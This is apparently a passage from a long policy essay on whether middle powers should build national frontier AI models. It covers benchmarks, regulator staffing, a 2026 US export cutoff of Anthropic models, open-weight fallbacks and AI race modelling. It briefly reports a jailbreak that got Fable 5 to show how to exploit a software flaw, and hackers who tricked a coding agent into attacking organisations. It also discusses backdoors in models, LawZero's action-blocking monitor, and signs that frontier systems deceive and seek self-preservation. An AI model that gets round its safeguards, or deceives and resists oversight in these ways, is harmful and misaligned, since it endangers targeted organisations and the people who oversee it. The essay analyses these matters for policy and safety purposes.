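Preparing for misuse is worthwhile whether or not the EU's rules work, but it cannot replace those rules. Good defences might have limited the damage at Hugging Face, but only OpenAI could have kept its models inside the test. Governments also defend themselves better when developers must report accidents to them. The two policies compete for political influence more than for money. The AI Office had 140 staff earlier in 2026, a tiny expense compared with any European defence budget.

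### Could a French medical exam steer American models?

A country can also influence foreign developers by writing the tests on which they compete. A proposal from April 2026 would have a middle power spend $100 million over five years on national benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. Anyone who wanted to sell AI to hospitals, courts or ministries would need a good score, so developers would spend their own money improving their models on whatever the country chose to test.

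The proposal's main example is French medicine. The Haute Autorité de Santé, the public body that assesses health treatments and products, would pay doctors to write 3,000 questions on diagnosis, medical law, French clinical guidelines and the names of French medicines. It would keep the questions secret, replace some each year, and publish the score of every leading model. It would then set a pass mark for AI that helps doctors make clinical decisions, and revise it every two years. The national health insurer would not pay for software that had not taken the test, and hospitals would use the scores when buying. Building the test would cost $10 million to $20 million, and maintaining it would cost $2 million to $3 million a year.

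Such a test would fill a gap. Schwab and colleagues found that most rules on evaluation specify a type of test but not the standard for passing it. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI is probably the closest existing example. It requires suppliers to verify a system before release and again after a major update, but it applies only to those who sell to the government.

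The French plan has some practical problems. Under EU law, medical software that has passed the common European checks can generally be sold in every member state, so France could not easily require its own exam before a tool is sold there. It has more freedom over what its insurer pays for and what its hospitals buy. The company selling a diagnostic tool may also not be the one that trained the model inside it. If the tool fails the exam, the seller can switch to another model or adapt the one it has, which may have little effect on OpenAI.

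The pass mark would also be hard to set. If today's models already pass, the test changes nothing, and if none can pass for years, French doctors lose useful tools. Scores can also rise quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7% in January 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% in February 2026. A mark that officials revise every two years would soon be out of date.

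The proposal's boldest claim is that benchmarks work about 100 times better than a national champion (a company that a state backs to compete on its behalf) at about 1% of the cost. The cost ratio depends on the programme.

| Programme | Budget | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's first model competition | $395 million | 25% |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | 8% |
| South Korea's new frontier programme | $3.5 billion | 3% |
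| Leicht's coalition project | $500 billion | 0.02% |

A 1% share would need a $10 billion programme. If maintenance began in the second year, the French test alone would cost $18 million to $32 million over five years, about the value of the computing used for Apertus.

The second half of the claim has no unit, so nobody can check it. Taken literally, the two halves together would mean that each dollar spent on benchmarks does 10,000 times as much good.

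Scores on well-known benchmarks have risen, but they would have risen even if nobody had trained for the tests, because models improved at almost everything over the same years. GPT-3 got 43.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, and leading models now get more than 92%. Scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software, rose from about 20% in early 2024 to more than 80% in 2025. Developers clearly cared about these results, since they put them at the top of their announcements.

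One of the proposal's own examples counts against it. On a test of school science in Hausa, a West African language, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% and GPT-4o scored 71.4%. OpenAI worked with outside researchers on this and other African-language tests for its safety report on GPT-4o, so most of the improvement had probably happened before the test existed. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is also a problem for the proposal. It was well known for years, but scores stayed near zero until OpenAI found a new way to train models to reason.

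FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for, provides better evidence. A company is unlikely to pay for hard tests unless they are useful to it. But the payment doesn't show how much training OpenAI redirected because of these problems, or whether it would be as interested in a test of French medicine.

A government could find out fairly cheaply whether publishing test scores makes models improve. It could write tests in several similar fields, publish the scores for half of them and keep the other half secret. If models then improved faster in the published fields, the publicity would be the likely cause. The French test might be worth its price even if publicity had no effect, because a hospital would still learn which products give good advice on French medicines, though it would also need to check that high scores go with better treatment of real patients.

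### Does a regulator need people who build models?

Regulators probably need some experience training large models. The most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what developers report about themselves. The open letter to EU leaders calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify such reports, including claims about computing and evaluation results. Someone who has trained a large model is more likely to notice that a figure is implausible or that a tester stopped too early.

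The EU is short of such people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A slightly earlier count, in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, found 40 of the office's staff working on AI safety. Britain's AISI is an advisory body with no powers, yet it has more than 100 technical staff, a much larger team than that of Europe's strongest regulator. Pour Demain, a policy group that also signed the letter, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

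A government can hire or buy expertise in AI without building a national model. The AI Office recruited its lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, from the University of Oxford, and he had previously worked at Stanford, the American research institute SRI International and TU Delft, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. METR has a contract to support the office's methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and the Commission has invited bids for work on evaluating AI agents.

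A national programme could plausibly give a regulator a better supply of engineers. People who left a leading laboratory two years ago may not know its current methods, and a country that trains its own models always has engineers to hire. But engineers who built a national model of the size that most countries can afford would not learn the leading companies' secrets either. They would learn how to run training, find faults and measure results, and a regulator's staff could learn much of that cheaply by training small models or adapting open-weight ones, as SEA-LION's developers did.

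Pay is a bigger obstacle, as Hogarth found when recruiting in 2023. If the EU hired the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends and paid them an average of €300,000 a year, it would spend €48 million, which is less than AISI's annual budget.

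## What if foreign models are cut off?

The strongest argument for building a national model is that governments can lose access to foreign ones. Without access, a government cannot test a foreign model, regulate it or use it to protect hospitals. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, then the most capable available. Foreigners regained access within weeks, but not because of the EU's AI Act or AISI's expertise.

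### The June 2026 withdrawal

Foreign access was growing at the start of June. Anthropic had let only about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview, the first version of Claude Mythos, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. On 2 June the company added 150 more in 15 countries, including power, healthcare and communications companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new partners included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and three South Korean technology companies, according to Capital Brief. Members of the access programme, Project Glasswing, had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

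On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national anywhere access to either model without a licence, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

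Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. He acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company had an obvious interest in that result, though it says CAISI's researchers also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

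On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release.

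The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. The filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The government dropped its restrictions on GPT-5.6 after CAISI tested the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set the general release for 9 July. Foreign customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days and waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6.

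### What AISI and allied governments lost

AISI had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Coleman and Lawrence write that the June controls then cut the institute off. Their commentary is not an official account, but it is consistent with the terms of Lutnick's order, which at first made no exception for allies. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so it lost at most about six weeks of access.

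Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. Some early testers kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but the two that confirmed this, Dragos and Cisco, are American companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The US government's order also cut off parts of its own National Security Agency from Mythos 5, according to Defense One (2026).

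ENISA's loss is less clear. Constantin's article lists the agency among those cut off, but ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. It may have lost a promise of access in June rather than a tool it was already using.

AISI suffered a different kind of setback the same month. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, though it did give it to comparable American organisations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first major model that a developer had withheld from AISI before launch, and Anthropic did not explain why. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access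 to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

### The case for building

The EU cannot make Washington restore European access to a model, even though it can order companies to withdraw models from the European market. Although AISI had as much technical skill as any public body in the world, the American exemptions went to American organisations. Anthropic says the ban ended after it worked with the US government and Amazon on new safeguards. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to its models, staff to work beside their testers, and computing power for their research.

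It probably helped that American customers had lost the models too. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have shut out only foreigners, and the Commerce Department would have faced much less pressure at home. A future ban could cut off only foreigners.

The French president warned after the withdrawal that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. But four things have to be true before that worry justifies building a national frontier model:

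- The best models matter so much that slightly worse ones would leave the country seriously exposed.
- Washington could withhold the best models for a long time.
- No available substitute would be good enough.
- The national model would be ready when the country needed it.

### How much do the best models matter?

They matter most in cybersecurity. In the July tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws. A country whose attackers have the better model could learn of its weaknesses too late. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such a country to an underfunded organisation with old software, which faces stronger attackers and cannot use the new defences.

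Yet most successful attacks don't need unknown flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with freely available tools. But it broke into only a few targets, and it sometimes invented results, so the hackers had to check them. Woodward and Rogoyski find that AI-run campaigns have so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They also think defenders can sort alerts, prioritise repairs and review code without a frontier model. For a country short of money, they write, a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure "almost certainly buys more protection today" than a pound spent on training models.

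There is less evidence that other uses require the best model. *Features and Targets* argues that a small lead could decide markets where one company wins most of the business, but gives no example of a company losing such a market to a rival with a slightly better model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best closed and open models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". At present, the premium looks high for finding unknown flaws in a power grid's software and low for the work of a tax office.

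### How long could a cut-off last?

An interruption of 19 days cannot justify a project that takes years. The risk of a cutoff could justify one only if a ban might last a year or more, and American law may make that difficult. The law firm Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department published opinions that using software remotely does not count as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. One Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

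But Congress could pass the bill, and companies may comply without an order. OpenAI held back the release of GPT-5.6 without one, though it objected to making such a process the "long-term default".

Commercial pressure works against a long ban, because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Encryption is also an encouraging precedent, though it applies more to open-weight models than to closed models like Fable. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because people could copy the software so easily. A closed model is harder to copy because it never leaves computers that the company controls.

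Winter-Levy expects Washington to restrict models more aggressively if progress speeds up and the American lead grows, because future models could have far greater military uses. Close allies might get better terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and gave 18 allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main requirements took effect.

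Washington and the developers can also restrict foreign users without cutting them off, by giving them slower service, lower usage limits or later access, or by granting access as a favour. Features and Targets cites reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used a trip to Japan to tell its government that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos.

A long ban on a few especially dangerous models is plausible, and even allies should plan for one. The June episode gives much less reason to expect a long ban on every good American model, because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale to foreigners throughout.

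### Could open-weight models fill the gap?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. By that measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, an American alternative, was 177 days behind.

Counting back Raschka's figures from 3 December gives 1 September and 9 June, the days Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. If the figures refer to those models, Ergo scores higher than anything on sale before Fable 5. A country that downloaded Ergo today would then have a better model, by this measure, than the ones foreigners were left with in June.

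Other estimates of the lag are mostly a little longer:

| Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average on its capability index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

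Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the difference between public and private benchmark results is a reason to suspect that public scores may overstate what open-weight models can do. A ministry should test a substitute on its own work before relying on it. Kimi K3's results on browser flaws suggest that the lag may also be longer for the uses that matter most.

A copy is no use without the machines to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, about as much as 15 of Nvidia's B200 chips hold. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which leaves room for users' conversations and makes the answers faster. At about $96,000 per installed chip, the price used earlier, 64 would cost roughly $6 million. A cluster of 1,000 chips, the number South Korea lent to each of its three teams, would be enough for 15 such installations.

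Relying on Chinese releases is risky because Moonshot could stop publishing its weights, or the Chinese government could forbid it to. Features and Targets notes that Alibaba had already kept two recent Qwen models closed, and that Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark partly for safety reasons. Publishing a model also makes it harder for a company to recover its training costs.

A Chinese model could also contain a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes its behaviour when a particular word or situation appears. Running the model offline would stop it from sending secrets abroad, but it could still write deliberately weak code. Researchers have no dependable way to rule out a backdoor. Ergo avoids the worry about Beijing, though users still have to trust Amazon.

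Washington might also object. In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns about the models, while Microsoft, Nvidia and others publicly defended open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. A later ban could put allies under pressure to stop using Chinese models just as they lost access to American ones. A ban could not erase copies they had already stored, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights themselves rather than rely on a website or cloud service.

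A stored copy of an open-weight model falls further behind the frontier over time. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by an average of 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, but the 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of four months, which implies a recent pace nearer 24 points a year. If new open releases stopped, a copy that began 8 points behind would be 22 to 32 points behind a year later. Open-weight models are therefore a good backup for a ban of a few months, but a poor one for a ban of several years unless someone keeps publishing better ones.

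### Would a national model be ready in time?

Only a model that already existed could have helped in June. Since a large data centre takes about two years to build, a government would have to start well before a ban and keep its model up to date for as long as American models remained available. The $500 billion that Leicht estimates for a coalition would in effect be an insurance premium of $125 billion a year.

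The insurance might also fail when the country needed it, because a US government willing to withhold models from allies for years could withhold chips too. Chips already installed would keep working, but the project could not easily expand while American developers moved ahead.

A national model would protect users against a ban much better than it would protect AISI's testers. AISI would still need access to American models, because its job is to find out what Mythos or GPT-6 Astra can do, and it could not learn that by testing a British model.

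### A national model as a fallback

As a fallback, Features and Targets proposes a state-backed laboratory in each country that would try to improve on the best open models. Domestic companies that don't want to depend on American suppliers would support it, as SoftBank, Sony and Honda already support Japan's national programme. The laboratory would take on engineers and computing power from weaker AI companies as they merged or gave up, and several national laboratories might later combine.

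Domestic companies and security agencies could build specialised tools on the national model. The country would also have more bargaining power, because losing access to American models would hurt it less.

The essay draws on the example of South Korea's steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country against building a large steelworks, since it lacked iron ore and neighbouring Japan had the world's most efficient producer. By 1981 the bank called the Korean steelmaker POSCO the most efficient in the world. A country can therefore acquire a strength it did not start with. But one success does not show how often such investments succeed, and a steelworks has years to recover its cost, while a model can lose its lead in months.

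The harder problem is that the laboratory has to beat models that are free to download. It could match last year's models fairly cheaply, but a ministry can already download those. To improve on the best free models, it would need to overtake the Chinese developer Moonshot. South Korea's vice-minister thinks that even getting close to China's best models will take about $7 billion of public and private money. *Features and Targets* does not give a budget for its own proposal.

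The laboratory would be most valuable if good open releases stopped or if a government could not trust the ones that remained. A country could prepare for this more cheaply by keeping a team that knows how to continue training the last good open-weight model. Singapore's SEA-LION team has done something similar on a small scale. The updated model would gradually fall behind the frontier, but the team would start with a strong model and would not have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

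### Guarantees, domestic inference and stored models

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection instead of building a frontier model. They want governments to negotiate guarantees of access to foreign models, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and remedies if the supply stops. Organisations that run critical services would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model in reserve and practise switching to it. The rest of the plan consists of capabilities that a country without a frontier developer can afford.

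| Capability | What the government gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Computers that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of data | Legal power over sensitive data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| Adapted models | Open-weight models adjusted for national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
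| Evaluation and skills | People who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

These costs are order-of-magnitude estimates, but a country could probably buy all four items for about as much as South Korea's first model competition, which cost $395 million. Nearly everything on the list would be useful even if no ban ever came.

Both plans prioritise access to American models and keep another model in reserve. They differ over whether a country should train that model itself or store one that somebody else has trained. If June's cutoff were repeated, storing one would clearly be better value. A bank that had practised switching could have moved from Fable 5 to an older Claude model or an open-weight one and kept working. But Features and Targets has the better plan if nobody publishes good models any more.

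Access guarantees are the least dependable layer. A guarantee matters most in a crisis, when an American president would be most tempted to break it. It could still be worth having if it gave allies some warning or kept their security agencies connected. Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to back such a bargain with its own resources, including sites for American data centres. They also want Britain to control enough computing power to run critical services during an interruption.

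### How far does the Galileo comparison go?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, bringing the combined cost of the three systems to tens of billions of dollars.

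That history supports the advocates of building in one important respect. The possibility that Washington might switch GPS off worried European governments enough that they did not wait for it to happen. The history also weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's case for negotiated guarantees, since they say American assurances never became fully credible. They think the problem is worse with AI, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

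The comparison fails on cost and timing. Even if the three satellite systems had cost $90 billion, that would be less than a fifth of Leicht's estimate for one four-year AI project. Galileo's engineers also had a nearly fixed target. A system that can locate a ship to within a few metres will still be useful in ten years, so Europe could take its time. An AI model that took ten years to match Fable 5 would be obsolete when it was finished.

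Galileo is useful even when GPS is working, because a phone can combine signals from both. A fallback model may go unused while people can get a better one, as South Korea found when many workplaces kept choosing Chinese models. Governments can also download free models that are three months behind the best ones, but Europe had no similar substitute for GPS.

A public computing centre with several stored models is a closer equivalent to Galileo than a national frontier model. Hospitals and researchers could use it every day, and its operators could replace the models as better ones appear. Its chips would still come mostly from American companies, but the US government could not switch them off as easily as it switched off Fable 5.

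## Would another frontier developer make AI safer?

Developers that fear falling behind may cut safety work to release their models sooner, and a middle power could add to that pressure by building a competitive frontier model. Many AI safety campaigners have been hesitant about European frontier models for this reason. Leicht calls it a bad reason to hesitate, although in early 2026 he considered cost a sound one.

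### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down.

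The risk of disaster depends only on the winning team's precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when e is 0 and as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

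s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team could do better by changing only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table applies all three formulas with µ = 1, where the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as giving up every precaution.

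| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 3 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 3 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

Adding a third team makes disaster more likely in every row of the table, and lower hostility makes it less likely. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to hurry if it leads and knows a rival is close. This finding counts against the comparisons of model capabilities that safety institutes publish, but Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust.

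An extra team adds less risk when the race is already crowded. If the teams are fully hostile and have no information, going from five teams to six raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 83%. More teams can even reduce the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

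Nobody has measured µ or e, so these percentages are not forecasts. The struggles of Meta and xAI suggest that developers differ greatly in skill, which would make the race less dangerous in the model.

### What happens when the newcomer starts far behind?

The model gives every team the same chance of leading, but a new state-backed developer would start well behind. The version in which all teams know each other's capabilities suits this case better. In that version, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

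Suppose hostility is at its maximum and the leader is 0.4 ahead of the second team. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A newcomer doesn't change that chance if it stays behind the second team, but raises it to 90% if it gets to within 0.1 of the leader.

A model like South Korea's Motif 3 probably puts little pressure on OpenAI to move faster, but a successful $500 billion coalition project would put a lot of pressure on it. A government therefore can't assume its model will be good enough to replace Fable 5 but too weak to make Anthropic hurry.

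Other governments might also react before the model was any good. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) warns that a national project could look threatening to other states, which might respond by racing and taking shortcuts on safety. He prefers a project led by the United States and shared with its allies, because a clear lead would leave more time for testing. He regards a joint project without the Americans as second best, partly because it would withhold allies' resources from the American project and slow it relative to China's. But his preferred plan would probably leave the main decisions to Washington, which is harder to recommend to allies after June 2026.

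Hostility could matter more than the number of teams. In every row of the table, three teams at e = 0.5 are safer than two at e = 1. A coalition that made the competition less hostile could therefore offset the risk it added by joining. But the paper's model uses a single value of e for all teams, and a European frontier AI would not obviously make the United States and China less hostile to each other.

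The model also leaves out regulation. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested adding a government regulator. A regulator that could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.8 would keep the chance of disaster at or below 20%, however many teams took part. If the rule applied only to European teams, less careful rivals would usually beat them.

The model also leaves out shared research. When one developer publishes a cheaper way to make models safe, its rivals can use it without slowing down, so a newcomer that did a lot of this research could help even if it never led. But the model also leaves out accidents by teams that don't win. The attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened during testing, and every new frontier developer would run similar tests.

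### The case for a public developer

The Oxford blueprint gives reasons to expect a multinational developer to be more careful than a company. It would not owe shareholders a quick profit, so it could spend more on making models trustworthy. Several governments would share its decisions. Abecassis and colleagues also expect a commitment to responsible development to attract researchers who are uneasy about working for today's companies. Those companies would then have to behave better to keep their staff, which the blueprint calls a "race-to-the-top".

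Belfield makes similar arguments for his American-led project, and most of them would apply to a coalition of middle powers. Partners would have to explain risky decisions to one another, and it would be hard to start a large training run in secret. They could also reassure rival states by sharing the safety assessments they prepared for each other, with sensitive details removed.

A public developer might also give voters more say, because they can vote out a government that ignores them but can't remove the head of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically useful thinking. In its polling, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported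 this finding.

These are good reasons to prefer a public developer to another private one, but they don't show that adding a public developer to the existing companies would reduce the risk. The blueprint also promises members stronger economies and armed forces, and urges them to act quickly while they still can. Much the same motives make the United States and China race. A minister who had spent tens of billions of dollars would find it hard to delay a model for six months because the safety team was worried.

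Anthropic's history is a reason for caution. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety, and it has since worked closely with government testers. It has also become one of the two or three strongest competitors among frontier developers. Its example may have improved other companies' habits, but it did not slow them down.

Spreading power across more developers also gives more people access to secrets. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company met even the third of five security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND, and the top two are meant to stop attacks by states. Reaching those top levels could require intrusive vetting, windowless offices and limits on foreign travel, which would make it harder to recruit scientists from many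 countries. If someone stole the coalition's model, careless developers could use it to catch up.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the Oxford blueprint, supports the argument about recruitment. In October, he appealed to researchers at the leading companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). If many followed his advice, a public project would find it easier to hire, but the companies would lose some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

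### LawZero and a different kind of system

Bengio is also trying to build something that would not compete directly with Claude or GPT. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, because he thought frontier systems were already showing signs of deception and self-preservation. It began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

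LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, would predict and explain without pursuing goals. LawZero believes that understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about what happens in the world. Scientist AI could be used to supervise AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was above a set limit.

The limit on each action's chance of causing harm would be hard to choose. If it were 1%, the monitor would allow an agent to take 1,000 independent actions that each had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, but the chance of at least one harmful result would be about 63%. A much lower limit might block so much ordinary work that customers switched the monitor off. The monitor would therefore have to judge long plans as well as single steps.

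Canada and Germany are now paying for a larger attempt. In February 2026 the two governments named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). LawZero (2026) reports that in September they promised it up to C$300 million. That is up to six times what Canada allotted to its safety institute over five years. The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

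The sum, a little over US$200 million, would rent enough chips for one or two training runs of 10²⁶ operations and leave little for salaries. That may be plenty if a fairly small model can supervise a much stronger one, but if the supervisor has to be about as capable as the agent it supervises, LawZero will eventually face the same costs as other frontier developers. It would also have to guard its work closely, because someone who stole a very knowledgeable system could try to add goals and turn it into an agent.

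LawZero can't make OpenAI or Anthropic use its monitor, though a regulator might. Its independence will also need watching. The nonprofit chose its legal form partly to protect itself from government pressure, but two governments have now promised it far more money than it started with. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described the funding as a way to strengthen the country's sovereign AI. Even so, funding LawZero is a better bet for safety than building a national copy of GPT, because other developers can use its work if it succeeds, and even a failure would add little to the AI race.

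### Could neutral countries check an agreement?

A country that stays out of the race to build frontier models might be able to help the United States and China limit it. Neither would trust the other's word about what was happening in its data centres. Inspectors from a third country would be more credible if their government had no frontier project that could benefit from what they saw, so building a rival model would make it harder for a country to take on this role.

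MIRI, an American nonprofit, says in its *Summary* (2026) that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Its technical governance team has drafted one possible agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans dangerous research. Members would also track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

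Belfield describes how such checks might work. Each advanced chip would be registered with a unique ID, and inspectors would track its movements and make random visits. Data centres would report how heavily their chips were used. Inspectors could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be running an undeclared training job, but the challenge would not reveal what it was computing.

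Middle powers could contribute to most of this. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies are important in the chip supply chain, so their records could help show where chips went. AISI's staff know how to test models, though inspection teams would also need specialists in hardware, cryptography and secure buildings.

Better algorithms are a serious problem for the scheme. Belfield assumed progress would keep depending on more computing, and he wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic's disclosures about its 2026 models suggest algorithms have improved that much. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs could therefore fail to cover dangerous advances. That is a reason to restrict research too, as MIRI proposes, but inspectors would find it much harder to tell what scientists have discovered than to count chips.

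China would see few middle powers as neutral. Britain, Canada and Australia share intelligence with the United States, and South Korea and Japan depend on it for defence. Singapore is a more promising candidate because it has brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

The clearest request for this work has come from a private funder. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for projects on middle powers, with applications due by 23 October 2026, and listed neutral verification as one role these countries could play. There is no comparable evidence that Washington or Beijing wants it, and they have no agreement of this kind to verify, so for now a government could reasonably pay for a small team to develop and test inspection methods, but not for a large inspectorate.

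### The proposal to prevent superintelligence

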